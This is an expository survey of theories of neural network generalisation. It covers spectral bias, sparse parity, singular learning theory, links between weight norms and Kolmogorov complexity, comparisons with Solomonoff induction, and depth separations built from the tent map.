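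Madhow and Wang (2026) proved in *Deep lifts* that random search can generalise well when a small network can compute the target function. Suppose a ReLU network of width w and depth d computes the target. A learner takes a larger network, of width W and depth D, and picks its weights uniformly from all those that fit n examples. With high probability, the learner's error rate is at most of order wdWD/n, ignoring logarithms. The larger network has about W²D weights, so if W = 1,000, w = 10 and d = 3, this bound is about 33 times smaller than one based on the number of weights.

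The proof places the small network inside the large one. Between two layers, the wW connections that lead into the w units in use must have particular values, but the other connections can have almost any value. A function that a small network can compute therefore occupies a large volume of weights in a large one. The extra factor d allows for small weight errors, which build up from layer to layer. The theorem also covers wrong labels, but if a fraction ε of the labels are wrong, the bound is of order Wε, which is uninformative for wide networks unless wrong labels are very rare.

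### Slow waves and simple statistics come first

Gradient training also fits some parts of a function before others. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019) trained a ReLU network to fit a sum of ten sine waves of different frequencies. The network fitted the low frequencies first, even when the high ones had larger amplitudes. This tendency is called spectral bias.

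A network with one input and one hidden layer of ReLU units shows where it comes from. Its graph consists of straight pieces. A unit with input weight w_j and output weight a_j bends the graph at one point and changes its slope by a_j|w_j|. Differentiating the function twice leaves only the bends, and also multiplies the component at frequency k by k². The size of that component is therefore at most

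(1/k²) × Σ |a_j w_j|.

To fit a wave of the same height but ten times the frequency, the network needs bends that are a hundred times larger in total. The training signal is also weaker. With squared-error loss, the gradient for a_j depends on how much the remaining error overlaps with unit j's output. That output contains little of any high frequency, so a high-frequency error hardly changes a_j.

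Spectral bias also depends on the data. Rahaman and colleagues found that networks learned high frequencies more easily when the inputs lay along a winding curve, because a function that changes slowly through the input space can change quickly along the curve.

Researchers can use statistics of the data to describe the order in which networks learn from photographs and text. The average brightness of each pixel is a first-order statistic, the covariance between two pixels is second-order, and patterns involving three or more pixels are higher-order. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023), in *Neural Networks Trained with SGD Learn Distributions of Increasing Complexity*, made copies of the CIFAR-10 photographs that preserved only the lower-order statistics of each class. Early in training, networks trained on the copies did as well on real photographs as networks trained on the originals.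 The networks trained on the simplest copies fell behind first.

In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) edited images of one class so that their low-order statistics matched those of another. Early in training, networks classified the edited images as members of the second class. The researchers also found evidence that language models first learn low-order statistics, which for text correspond to the frequencies of single words and short word sequences.

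### Parity is easy to express and hard to find

In sparse parity, the label is the parity of k relevant bits among n, and the learner has to find out which bits they are. If the inputs are uniformly random, any set of bits that leaves out a relevant one is independent of the label, so a network that starts with low-order statistics can learn nothing about the label from them.

Take n = 50 and k = 3, and let s be the number of 1s among the relevant bits. Three ReLU units are enough, because

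ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 2)

equals 0, 1, 0 and 1 for s = 0, 1, 2 and 3. There are 19,600 ways to choose three bits from 50, so it takes only about 14 bits to specify the right choice. Each random example rules out about half of the wrong choices, and 25 examples would almost certainly leave only the right one.

To learn a parity of k = 3 relevant bits among n = 50 inputs, gradient methods need roughly n^k steps, or 50³ = 125,000. A fourth relevant bit adds one unit to the network but raises the estimate to 6.25 million steps. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) cites experiments by Barak and colleagues in which standard networks learned sparse parities after about n^O(k) steps. The step counts above are rough because that expression doesn't specify the constant in the exponent.

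The search takes so long because the gradients at the start of training differ only slightly between relevant and irrelevant bits. If the bits are written as −1 and +1, parity is the product of the relevant bits, up to its sign. For a hidden unit's weight on a relevant bit, the gradient depends on the correlation between the product of the other two relevant bits and whether the unit is active. If all 50 weights have similar sizes, two bits barely affect whether the unit is active, so the correlation is of order 1/n. For an irrelevant bit, the product contains that bit and all three relevant ones, and the correlation is of order 1/n². SGD has to amplify this small difference through many noisy steps, while accuracy stays close to chance before rising suddenly.

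A different algorithm can avoid the problem by treating each example as a linear equation modulo 2. A little over 50 error-free random examples usually determine the answer, and Gaussian elimination finds it quickly. The difficulty comes from learning from averages over many examples, as gradient methods do.

More data can even make the search slower. Paren trained transformers for 10,000 steps on parities of half the input bits. Final accuracy was sometimes lower when the training set had more distinct examples. Accuracy on the training examples was also low, so the networks were learning too slowly rather than memorising the data. Allowing more steps for larger training sets weakened the effect but did not remove it. Fully connected networks improved steadily with more data, but the contrast may not be due to architecture alone, because the transformers had about 35 times as many weights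 and used different training settings.

### Volume as a measure of complexity

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures the complexity of a solution by the volume of weights around it that do almost as well. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. A smaller λ means that more of the nearby weights still have a loss within ε of the minimum as ε shrinks.

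If the loss is w² for a single weight w, the acceptable weights lie between −√ε and √ε, so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, they lie between −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. A weight with no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. In an ordinary statistical model with p weights that all matter separately, λ = p/2. In a neural network λ is often smaller, because many weights matter only in combination. If the loss is (w1w2)², for example, the loss is small when either weight is close enough to zero, and λ is 1/2 for the pair.

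In Bayesian learning from n examples, the cost of a region of weights is approximately

n × (loss at its best point) + λ ln n,

and the region with the lowest cost gets most of the probability. With a million examples, the weight with loss w² adds about 10 bits and the weight with loss w⁴ about 5. The online introduction *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* argues on this basis that generalisation is not only a matter of broad basins. A measure of breadth based on curvature would treat the w⁴ weight like an unused one, since both have zero curvature at the minimum, but λ distinguishes them.

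The learning coefficient λ resembles a description length but can differ from the length of the shortest program. One example is a universal machine that occasionally misreads a symbol of its program, with the error rates as the adjustable weights. A symbol that must be read correctly every time adds 1/2 to λ. A symbol adds at most 1/(s + 2) if the program still gives the right output after up to s misreadings of it. Two programs of the same length with the same outputs can therefore have different values of λ, and Bayesian learning favours the one that corrects misreadings.

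It is also unclear how well λ predicts the results of gradient training, because the theory describes Bayesian learning with many examples. In Peleg and Hein's experiments with 16 images, SGD consistently found accurate solutions that occupied only a small part of the volume of weights that fit the data.

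## Theorems that tie small weights to short descriptions

Engineers usually train networks by gradient descent with weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. Weight decay often improves accuracy on new examples. This may be because the size of the smallest weights that can compute a function measures the length of the function's description. The usual measure of size is the norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

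Small weights do not imply a short description when the weights can be any real numbers. Shrinking all the weights of a ReLU network without bias terms by the same factor only rescales its output, so a classifier's norm can approach zero without any change in its labels. To get a meaningful minimum, theorems either restrict the weights to a grid of values or multiply each weight by its effect on the output.

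### Two-layer networks and logical formulas

In the simplest case, *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data* (Mingard, Seier and colleagues, 2025) matches a type of two-layer network one-to-one with DNF formulas. Mingard's doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), gives the construction. Each hidden unit computes one AND term. Its weight is 1 for a variable that appears unnegated in the term, −1 for a negated variable and 0 for an absent one, and its bias is 1 minus the number of weights equal to 1. For x1 AND NOT x2, the bias is 0, so the unit's total is x1 − x2, which is 1 when x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 and at most 0 otherwise. The second layer combines the units with OR, and a switch can negate the result.

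Every non-zero weight in the first layer adds 1 to the squared norm and one literal to the formula. The smallest squared norm of the first layer is therefore exactly K_DNF(f), the fewest literals in any DNF for f or its negation. The equality holds for any number of inputs.

Gradient descent cannot train weights that take only three values, so Mingard used a sampler that proposes random changes to the weights and usually rejects those that increase the training error. Weight decay makes it less likely to accept changes that increase the norm. If λ is the strength of the decay, he estimates that the probability of f after training on S is proportional to

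e^(−λK_DNF(f)) × P_B(f|S),

where P_B(f|S) is the probability without decay. The estimate assumes that the smallest weights for f dominate the total, which is doubtful for the λ = 0.01 in his experiments. At that strength, 100 extra non-zero weights make a setting less probable by a factor of only 2.7, and far more settings have them.

Weight decay still had the expected effect. When the target was the parity of four of seven inputs, one network trained without decay reached 89% test accuracy, while one trained with decay reached 100% and learned the shortest DNF, which has eight terms. The benefit disappeared for parities of more than four bits.

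For the parity of all seven bits, more training data made test accuracy worse. The DNF language explains this, because the shortest formula mislabels any unseen input whose seven neighbours, each one bit away, are all in the training set. If the input's true label is 1, its neighbours are all 0, so labelling it correctly would take an extra seven-literal term, and the shortest formula labels it 0. If its true label is 0, its neighbours are all 1, and a term that covers both the input and a neighbour is one literal shorter than a term for the neighbour alone, so the shortest formula labels the input 1.

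### Residual networks and circuits

*Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) relates networks with residual connections to circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates. A circuit can only approximate a real-valued function, so Jacot measures how the number of gates grows as the permitted error ε shrinks.

Jacot's measure of a network, R, is more complicated than a norm. In simplified form, it is the sum, over all weights, of the weight's size times how strongly the output responds to that weight. To turn a network into a circuit, he deletes connections at random and strengthens the rest to compensate. Up to constant factors, R²/ε² connections are enough to keep the error within ε. If R = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is about 10,000 connections, however large the original network was. Replacing each remaining connection with gates gives a circuit of the same size, up to logarithmic factors.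 To turn circuits into a network, he combines a series of increasingly accurate circuits into one residual network and bounds its R.

Converting a circuit to a network and back can square the number of gates, so a function with a 1,000-gate circuit might end up with a million-gate one. Jacot suspects that this happens only for functions whose circuits have very irregular intermediate steps. R also depends on how smooth the function is. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 needs few gates, but a network can match it closely only with a large R.

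The result could matter for training because finding the smallest circuit normally requires a brute-force search. Suppose a circuit needs about ε^(−γ) gates to reach error ε. Jacot proves that when γ is greater than 2, his measure of circuit complexity is convex up to a constant factor, so a mixture of simple functions cannot be much more complex than the functions in it. In convex problems, gradual improvement can lead to the best solution. He has not proved that gradient descent finds that solution here, and weight decay reduces the ordinary norm rather than R.

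### Looped transformers and programs

A transformer is a network that processes a sequence of symbols using attention layers, which let each position collect information from others. An ordinary transformer runs through its layers once for each output. Musat (2026, *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*) studies a looped transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly and adds a position to its memory at every step, so it can run any program. Its weights are multiples of a fixed number δ, up to a fixed maximum.

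Let N(f) be the smallest squared norm of a looped transformer that computes f, divided by δ². Musat proves that

N(f) ~ K(f) / log2 K(f),

which means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. For comparison, if K(f) is 2^20 bits, or about a million, the right-hand side is about 52,000.

The proof first turns a network into a program. Each non-zero weight contributes at least 1 to N, so the network has at most N non-zero weights. Deleting every unit that has no non-zero incoming weight leaves at most about N units. The program lists the remaining weights. Recording each weight's position takes about log2 N bits, and recording the weights' values and how many lie in each row takes a constant number of bits per weight. A fixed simulator then runs the network from this list. The program has at most N log2 N bits plus a constant multiple of N, so N cannot be much smaller than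 K/log2 K.

The other half of the proof turns a program into a network. Since the values on the grid hold only a few bits each, Musat stores the program in the positions of the non-zero weights. A b × b matrix with k non-zero entries can have at least (b²/k)^k patterns. For an n-bit program, he chooses b and k so that there are at least 2^n patterns and each non-zero entry stores close to log2 n bits. Two counters track the current row and column. At each step the network reads one entry and copies it into its memory, and a built-in interpreter then decodes the pattern and runs the program. The counters need a number of weights proportional to b, and the interpreter has a fixed size, so both become negligible for long programs.

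However, the programs have to be very long. With the matrix size in Musat's proof, a million-bit program takes about 375,000 non-zero entries, over seven times as many as K/log2 K. A better choice of b would narrow the gap, but the theorem gives no guarantee at any particular size.

Musat also shows that weight decay can act as a compressor. Suppose training minimises the number of bits needed to encode the training labels plus λ times the squared norm. With the correct λ, the best possible solution compresses the data as well, in the limit, as the function that minimises the label bits plus K(f). The correct λ depends on the length of the best compression, which is uncomputable, but only on the logarithm of that length, so a rough estimate would be enough.

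### The growth of parity's cost

Parity shows how much these languages differ. Each extra input bit more than doubles the length of parity's DNF but adds only one XOR gate to its circuit, or a few gates if the circuit uses only AND, OR and NOT. A program for parity can loop over the bits and flip its answer at every 1, and the same program works for any number of bits.

| Input bits | DNF literals | XOR gates | Program |
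|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,120 | 9 | one fixed loop |
| 20 | 10,485,760 | 19 | the same loop |
| 40 | about 22 trillion | 39 | the same loop |

A looped transformer can likewise compute parity at every length with a fixed set of weights, because it can simulate a machine that runs this loop. Musat's formula does not give the size of those weights, since it applies only as K(f) grows without limit. The gate count is also only a guide for residual networks, because Jacot's theorem concerns approximations to continuous functions.

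A two-layer network can compute parity without the exponential size of the DNF network. The previous section showed how ReLU units compute the parity of three bits from the number of 1s in the input. The same method works for n bits with n units, each connected to every input, so the first layer has n² non-zero weights. For seven bits that is 49 weights, compared with 448 literals in the DNF. The method requires freely chosen thresholds and output weights of both signs, and Mingard's network allows neither. The description language therefore depends on the permitted weights as well as the wiring.

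### Good solutions that training misses

A theorem about the smallest weights is useful for training only if training can find those weights. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, tested a related idea with parity. They designed a measure of description length for transformer weights to use in place of the norm, and added it to the number of bits needed to encode the training labels.

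In Shaw and colleagues' construction, most of the weights form a fixed interpreter, and adjustable symbols placed before the input store the program. Describing the weights then takes as many bits as the program, plus a constant. Any real transformer has limited layers and memory, so they prove that the total description is optimal, up to a constant, only as those limits grow. All layers share the same weights, since otherwise a longer computation would need a longer description. They also considered storing the program in the fully connected layers, but the number of weights then grew with the square of the program's length. Musat's pattern also sits in a large matrix, but his measure counts only the non-zero entries.

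For the experiment, they made a version of the measure that gradient descent can minimise. It gives short codes to weights that cluster around a few shared values and uses few bits for weights whose exact values don't matter. They tested transformers on sequences longer than any in the training data.

| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits for the weights | Accuracy on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
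| Set by hand | Description length | 870 | 100% |
| Random | Description length | 2.8 million | 60.4% |
| Random | Standard | not measured | 56.4% |

All three networks fitted the training data perfectly. The hand-set weights had a far lower total description length and gave the right answers on longer inputs, so the objective ranked the solutions correctly, but gradient descent failed to find the short one. In a smaller test, Shaw and colleagues saw the weight values settle into one broad cluster instead of several narrow ones, which may partly explain the failure. Weight decay could face the same difficulty, because Musat's theorem also covers only the best possible solution, not training.

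### Small weights and large volumes

The smallest norm that computes f also differs from the probability P(f) that random weights compute it. In Mingard's DNF network, the function that copies x1 needs one literal, and the AND of seven bits needs seven. Suppose the network has 128 hidden units and each first-layer weight is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. To copy x1, practically every unit must have the same non-zero weight on x1, which happens with probability about 3^(−128). For AND, the units only have to leave one input uncovered while covering the others, and the switch then negates the result. About one random network in 5,000 does this. So −log2 P(f) is about 200 bits for copying x1 and about 12 bits for AND, even though copying x1 needs the smaller norm.

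Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, uses volume rather than norm as the description length. He considers Bayesian learning that starts with all weights in a large box equally likely. Choose any setting w* in the box, and let V be the fraction of the box where the network's predictions stay within a tolerance ε of those at w* on every possible input. After N examples,

total error ≤ −log2 V + Nε + total error of w*,

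where the errors are expected values in bits, and ε is measured in bits per example. If V is 2^(−1,000) and ε is 0.001, the learner makes at most 2,000 more bits of error than w* over a million examples.

Unlike the results of singular learning theory, this bound does not require the inputs to come from one fixed distribution. It still applies if, for example, a network learns from photographs of animals outdoors and is then given photographs taken indoors. In exchange, V includes only weights that agree with w* on all inputs, instead of on average over the training distribution. The bound is also useful only if w* predicts well on the new inputs.

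The argument works for any family of functions with adjustable numbers, including polynomials, so it does not show that networks favour short programs. To show that, one would have to prove that every short program fills a correspondingly large volume of weight space, which Bushnaq thinks is probably false for arbitrary architectures. He tried to prove it for transformers that write out intermediate steps, which can run any program, but could not stop unused weights from interfering with the computation. His attempts gave descriptions longer than the program by a constant factor, not just by a constant number of bits.

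Musat reached a partly negative result for looped transformers of increasing width, with every weight drawn independently from the same distribution. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, the probability of drawing a network with a norm below any fixed value falls to zero. If the expected number stays finite, almost none of the networks produce any output, because a few non-zero weights scattered over a huge network almost never form a working path. A prior over short programs, by contrast, gives each working program a fixed probability above zero.

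Assigning probabilities directly from the norm does not work either. If each function f had a probability proportional to β^(−N(f)) for some constant β, that probability would fall only as fast as β^(−K/log2 K) as the function's complexity K increased. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so the total would be infinite for any β. Musat leaves open whether independently drawn weights could still give a sensible prior over functions when the expected number of non-zero weights is infinite. In that case, the probability of short programs would have to come from networks with large norms.

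## Whether neural networks approximate a universal simplicity prior

Some researchers think that successful neural networks all share roughly the same bias, towards functions that short programs compute. If they are right, the choice of architecture matters less than the comparison of DNFs, circuits and threshold units suggests, because the length of a function's shortest program differs by at most a constant between universal programming languages. The ideal behind this view is Solomonoff induction, a prediction method Ray Solomonoff published in 1964.

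### The universal prior and its guarantee

Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence one bit at a time. Suppose a universal machine reads coin flips as its program and writes output bits as it runs, without ever erasing one. The universal prior M(x) is the probability that the output begins with the string x. A program p of ℓ(p) bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ(p)), so

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum covers the programs that produce x, each cut off at the last bit the machine needs to read. After x, the probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x). Some programs stop printing, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 can add up to less than 1.

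Log loss measures how well a predictor does. A predictor that gave probability q to the bit that occurred loses −log2 q bits, which is 1 bit for q = 1/2 and about 0.0145 bits for q = 0.99. Over a whole sequence x, the probabilities multiply and the losses add, so a predictor ν that gives x the probability ν(x) loses −log2 ν(x) bits in total.

M is also a weighted mixture of predictors. The first few coin flips select a predictor ν_i, whose code comes up with probability w_i, and the remaining flips supply any randomness it needs. This gives M(x) = Σ w_i ν_i(x). No term is negative, so M(x) ≥ w_i ν_i(x) for every i, and therefore

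−log2 M(x) ≤ −log2 ν_i(x) − log2 w_i.

The mixture M includes every predictor that a computer can run. M's extra loss compared with any one of them, called its regret, is at most −log2 of that predictor's prior weight. For example, suppose a predictor has a 10-bit code and always gives the correct bit a probability of 0.99. Over 1,000 bits it loses 14.5 bits, so M loses at most 24.5, whereas guessing at random loses 1,000. Over a million bits, M's regret is still at most 10.

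The proof works for any positive weights that add up to at most 1, whether or not they favour short programs. Sterkenburg therefore attributes the guarantee to the breadth of the mixture and doubts that the preference for simplicity adds anything to it. The weights only determine which predictors M can match with little extra error. He also points out that suitably biased coin flips give a universal prior, although a program's probability then depends on more than its length.

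### Simple sequences, and tables turned into images

The strong form of the claim about networks is that P(f) stays close to 2^(−K(f)), from above and below, in any architecture that generalises well. Few researchers state it this precisely. Mingard, Rees and colleagues wrote only of a qualitative similarity between Solomonoff induction and networks with a simplicity bias, while Ebtekar and colleagues see evidence that the most advanced AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that real data have low Kolmogorov complexity and that networks of many kinds are biased towards such data.

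To test language models, Goldblum and colleagues designed small languages that generate number sequences from formulas. The languages were small enough that the length of the shortest formula for a sequence could be measured directly. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 assigned exponentially higher probability to sequences with shorter formulas, and the larger versions had a stronger preference. This preference could have come from training, since simple number sequences are common in the text GPT-3 was trained on. But the researchers also found a preference for simple sequences in untrained GPT models with random weights. The tests of untrained GPT-2 copies showed that the strength of this preference depends on the type of unit.

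In their other main experiment, the researchers tested convolutional networks on tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays. They turned each row into an image with one pixel per column. Neighbouring pixels in these images have no special relationship, yet the networks fitted the correct labels better than random labels.

The researchers then calculated how much worse the networks could do on new data. If a trained network compresses to K bits and has seen n examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate on new examples exceeds its training error by at most

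√((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

With 95% confidence, a network that compresses to 10,000 bits after training on 100,000 examples would be at most 19 percentage points less accurate on new data than on those examples. Bounds of this type accounted for most of the networks' accuracy on the tables.

This is good evidence that convolutional networks can find compressible rules in data unlike images, but weak evidence for the strong claim. The researchers choose the prior 2^(−K) when they calculate the bound, so the bound would hold even if random weights produced functions in quite different proportions. A network can also satisfy the bound while doing worse than one designed for tabular data.

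Goldblum and colleagues add that a learner can try many models and keep the one that does best on held-out data, with little overfitting. The regret bound shows why considering many models adds little loss, since an equal mixture of 1,000 predictors loses at most 10 bits more than the best of them. But in that case the generality comes from the mixture, and the individual architectures can have very different biases.

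### Networks trained on random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried to teach networks the universal prior. They ran random programs on a universal machine and trained networks, including transformers and LSTMs, to predict the outputs. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a memory of earlier symbols. Random programs produce outputs in the proportions given by M, so a network with the lowest possible log loss on unlimited outputs would predict exactly as M does.

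Programs can run forever, so the researchers limited their length, running time and output length. This gives a computable version of M that approaches M as the limits increase. Uniformly random programs rarely do anything interesting. Drawing programs from a different distribution produced 137 times as many interesting ones, and the researchers proved that this distribution also gives a universal prior, but for a different machine.

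One test used sequences for which the optimal predictor was known. Each sequence came from a randomly chosen source in which the next symbol depends on the last few symbols, and the context determines how many of them matter. The largest transformers and LSTMs matched the optimal Bayesian predictor on sequences of 256 symbols. Large transformers trained on the random programs also did well on other tasks.

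The networks match the optimal predictor for these sources, which shows that a network can learn to act as a Bayesian mixture, but this mixture is far smaller than one over all programs. The theory for the full prior assumes that the network can represent M and that training finds the right weights. Grau-Moya and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic and note that a network's own bias matters less when data are unlimited. The experiment therefore tests whether suitable data can give a network something like a universal prior, not the strong claim that architectures already have one. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any finite set of program outputs does not determine behaviour on other inputs, so the networks' own bias must explain part of their success. They recommend measuring that bias before training.

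The machine that generates the data is a further complication. According to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), an ideal learner in this experiment would keep a prior over many universal priors, which is as uncomputable as Solomonoff's original method.

### Algorithms inside trained networks

The essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* approaches the question by looking inside trained networks. It hypothesizes that deep learning works because training searches for simple algorithms built from reusable parts.

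Its main example, from experiments by Power, Nanda and their colleagues, is a small transformer that learns to add two numbers and take the remainder after division by 113. Training uses about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorises the answers for these pairs but does no better than chance on the rest. Much later in training, its accuracy on the unseen pairs jumps to almost 100%.

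By then the network represents each number as an angle, so it can add two numbers a and b by adding angles. It scores each possible answer c using

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

for several whole numbers k. For the correct answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so every cosine equals 1. For a wrong answer, the cosines differ from one value of k to another and partly cancel. Researchers confirmed this account by removing parts of the mechanism and observing the effect.

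The memorised answers already fitted the training data, so something other than fit made the network switch to the algorithm. The function it learned has a very short program, as the strong claim predicts. A programmer would add the numbers and take the remainder, but the network uses angles, probably because they suit a system that multiplies and adds real numbers. A function can therefore be simple for both a network and a programming language, but for different reasons.

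The essay's other detailed example is InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Olah and colleagues traced its connections and found a unit that detects cars by combining units for wheels, windows and car bodies. Those units use detectors for edges and curves, which the network also uses to recognise other objects.

These cases make it hard to argue that networks only store examples or fit arbitrary curves. They don't show how common such algorithms are, because researchers can describe only the mechanisms they find. By the essay's own account, they also don't establish a consistent bias towards simplicity or explain how gradient descent finds the algorithms.

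### Simplicity relative to available information

Ebtekar and colleagues agree with Goldblum and colleagues that algorithmic information theory can explain generalisation, but they define low complexity relative to the information the learner already has. Their measure, accessibility, is how short a program can be when it may use all of that information. The text of *Hamlet*, for example, is long, but anyone with an internet connection can retrieve it with a short command.

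To make this exact, they give the universal machine an extra tape q that holds the learner's information. M^q(x) is then the probability that a random program prints x when it can read q. For a predictor whose code is p, they prove that

regret of M^q ≤ log2 [M^(p,q)(x) / M^q(x)] + a constant,

where M^(p,q) can read both p and q. The logarithm is the number of bits by which access to p shortens the description of the data x. A predictor that has 1,000 unpredictable test answers in its code can beat M^q by about 1,000 bits. If its code instead contains a billion random bits unrelated to the data, the new bound stays small, while a bound based on code length would allow a regret of a billion bits.

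Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short program can create information about the data that the program did not already contain. So a learner with unlimited computing time has no realistic alternative that does much better than M^q. This is a stronger argument for Solomonoff induction than the claim that the world is simple, because it holds for any data.

The result's implications for neural networks are less clear. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that q might contain common computing operations for an untrained network, and the training data for a trained one. If q has to include the operations that an architecture performs easily, then q differs between architectures, and the theorem gives no reason to expect them to prefer the same functions when data are scarce. The researchers leave open how much of the transformer's design is a historical accident and how much follows from the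 task of predicting language, and whether large regions of weight space favour all short programs rather than functions that small networks compute.

### What a computable learner cannot have

Any neural network is a computable predictor, and an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that no computable predictor can have Solomonoff's guarantee. In Sterkenburg's version, we take any computable predictor and build a sequence that it predicts badly. At each step, we calculate the predictor's probabilities for the next bit and choose the bit with the lower probability, or either bit if they are equal. The predictor's loss is therefore at least one bit per step. But a program can generate this sequence, so another computable predictor has zero loss on it.

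Such sequences are unlikely to arise by accident, and a network could still do well on ordinary data. Ebtekar and colleagues treat Solomonoff induction, which assumes unlimited computing time, as an ideal against which to measure practical systems.

Sterkenburg's objection to the word "approximate" is harder to answer. He shows that for any computable predictor, one can choose a universal machine and a limit on running time so that the predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction. The machine only has to give that predictor a short code, and the limit has to exclude all other predictors. So even a network biased towards complex functions would qualify. To make a definite claim, a researcher has to name the machine and measure how far the network's prior is from that machine's universal prior. The invariance theorem does not remove this problem for functions as small as those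 in the experiments.

Sterkenburg makes the same criticism of the seven-bit experiments. The experiments showed that P(f) follows Lempel-Ziv complexity, which he finds interesting, but he sees little point in treating one compression method as a stand-in for a universal prior. He would rather ask which data suit that bias.

Running time is another difference. Kolmogorov complexity ignores it, so a three-line program that scrambles a number a billion times still counts as simple. A fixed-depth network cannot in general reproduce that program's output, and even looped transformers have limited running time in practice. So networks could at most approximate a prior over programs that finish quickly.

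Even functions that fast programs can compute may be improbable under random weights or hard to learn. The AND of 100 bits has a short program but a tiny probability under random weights, and Musat's negative result for independently drawn weights also supports this. Gradient descent is slow to learn sparse parity, whereas a learner with a universal prior would lose few bits on it.

### Architectures tuned to one task

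If standard transformers already had a nearly universal bias, small changes to their design should bring little benefit on tasks that short programs can solve. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested such changes. A transformer's two main non-linear operations are the GELU function in its fully connected layers and the softmax in its attention layers, which turns scores into proportions. The researchers replaced both with adjustable curves made of straight segments.

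They adjusted the curves on data held out from weight training and shared the same curves across several networks with different random weights, which kept the curves from fitting the quirks of one network. They then froze the curves and trained new networks from scratch, so that any improvement came from the architecture.

On eight small algorithmic tasks, the tuned architectures did much better than a standard transformer. They learned four-digit addition and nested arithmetic two to three times as fast, and their results varied less between runs. In nested arithmetic, the tuned version avoided the errors that the standard transformer made on new examples after fitting the training examples. The benefits rarely carried over to other tasks. Curves tuned for addition helped with addition in reversed digit order, but many other combinations of curve and task did worse than the standard transformer.

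Gains in language modelling were small. On a collection of simple children's stories, the best tuned architectures changed next-word prediction accuracy by −0.1 to +2.4 percentage points, depending on network size. Gains were somewhat larger for computer code. Curves tuned on one collection of text or code worked about equally well on the others. Tuning the softmax did not help, so it may already be close to the best choice of its kind.

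The gains were also clearer when networks predicted single characters instead of longer pieces of text. Teney and colleagues suggest that predicting characters requires learning a more complex function. They cite their 2025 paper *Do we always need the simplicity bias?* to support the claim that learned non-linearities help networks represent complex functions.

A specialised architecture can outperform a general one even if the general one is nearly universal, because the regret bound allows the specialist an advantage of a fixed number of bits. The copying task is a more direct problem for the strong claim. The standard transformer was trained on sequences of 2 to 10 symbols and failed completely on longer ones, although the program "repeat the input" is about as short as a program can be. Combining tuned curves with a different way of marking positions improved accuracy on longer sequences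 but did not solve the task.

These networks were much smaller than commercial language models, and Teney and colleagues accept that more data might remove the differences. They also did not tune one architecture for several tasks at once, so a single design might still do well on all of them.

### The version that the evidence supports

The experiments support the limited claim that common architectures with standard units tend to produce functions that are simple on several computable measures, and that this tendency helps with many kinds of real data, including some the designers never had in mind. The results for language and code suggest that the standard transformer's bias suits a wide range of human text fairly well.

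These results do not support the claim that P(f) stays close to 2^(−K(f)), or that all successful architectures share one prior. Copying, parity and AND all have very short programs, yet networks fail on them, and small changes to a transformer's units can change which algorithmic tasks it learns easily. Solomonoff induction is still a useful standard for comparison, but it does not predict which short programs will be hard for a given architecture to learn. That depends on the architecture's depth, its connections and the operations it repeats.

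## What depth makes cheap: functions built from functions

The depth of a network is its number of layers. With a single hidden layer, every hidden unit works directly on the inputs. In a deeper network, later units work on the outputs of earlier ones. Many later units can use the same intermediate result, which saves units, as a circuit saves gates by using one gate's output in several places. A depth separation is a proof that some function needs far fewer units in a deep network than in a shallow one.

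### Folding a line ten times

The standard example uses the tent map, a function on the numbers from 0 to 1 whose graph rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0. Two ReLU units are enough to compute it:

T(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2).

The tent map T stretches each half of the interval over the whole interval, reversing the right half. The next layer's function is therefore repeated, once on each half. Applying T twice gives two peaks, and a third application gives four. Telgarsky (2016) showed in *Benefits of depth in neural networks* that k applications give 2^(k−1) peaks, and so 2^k straight pieces. A network with ten hidden layers of two units each can apply T ten times, which gives 1,024 pieces.

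A network with one hidden layer needs at least 1,023 units for the same function, because each ReLU unit bends the graph at one point and the function's 1,024 straight pieces meet at 1,023 bends.

*Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (Telgarsky, 2015) gives a counting argument that covers any number of layers. If we add a function with a pieces to one with b pieces, the sum can bend only where one of them bends, so it has at most a + b pieces. If we compose them, each piece of the inner function can range over all the pieces of the outer one, so the result can have up to a × b pieces. A network adds the outputs of units within a layer and composes successive layers, so with l hidden layers of w ReLU units it has at most (2w)^l pieces, a bound that grows exponentially with the number of layers.

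Intermediate depths already greatly reduce the number of units. Two hidden layers can each perform five of the ten folds, using 32 units per layer. The table gives the total number of units in such constructions.

| Hidden layers | Units for 10 compositions | Units for 20 compositions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| 2 | 64 | 2,048 |
| 5 | 20 | 80 |
| 10 | 20 | 40 |

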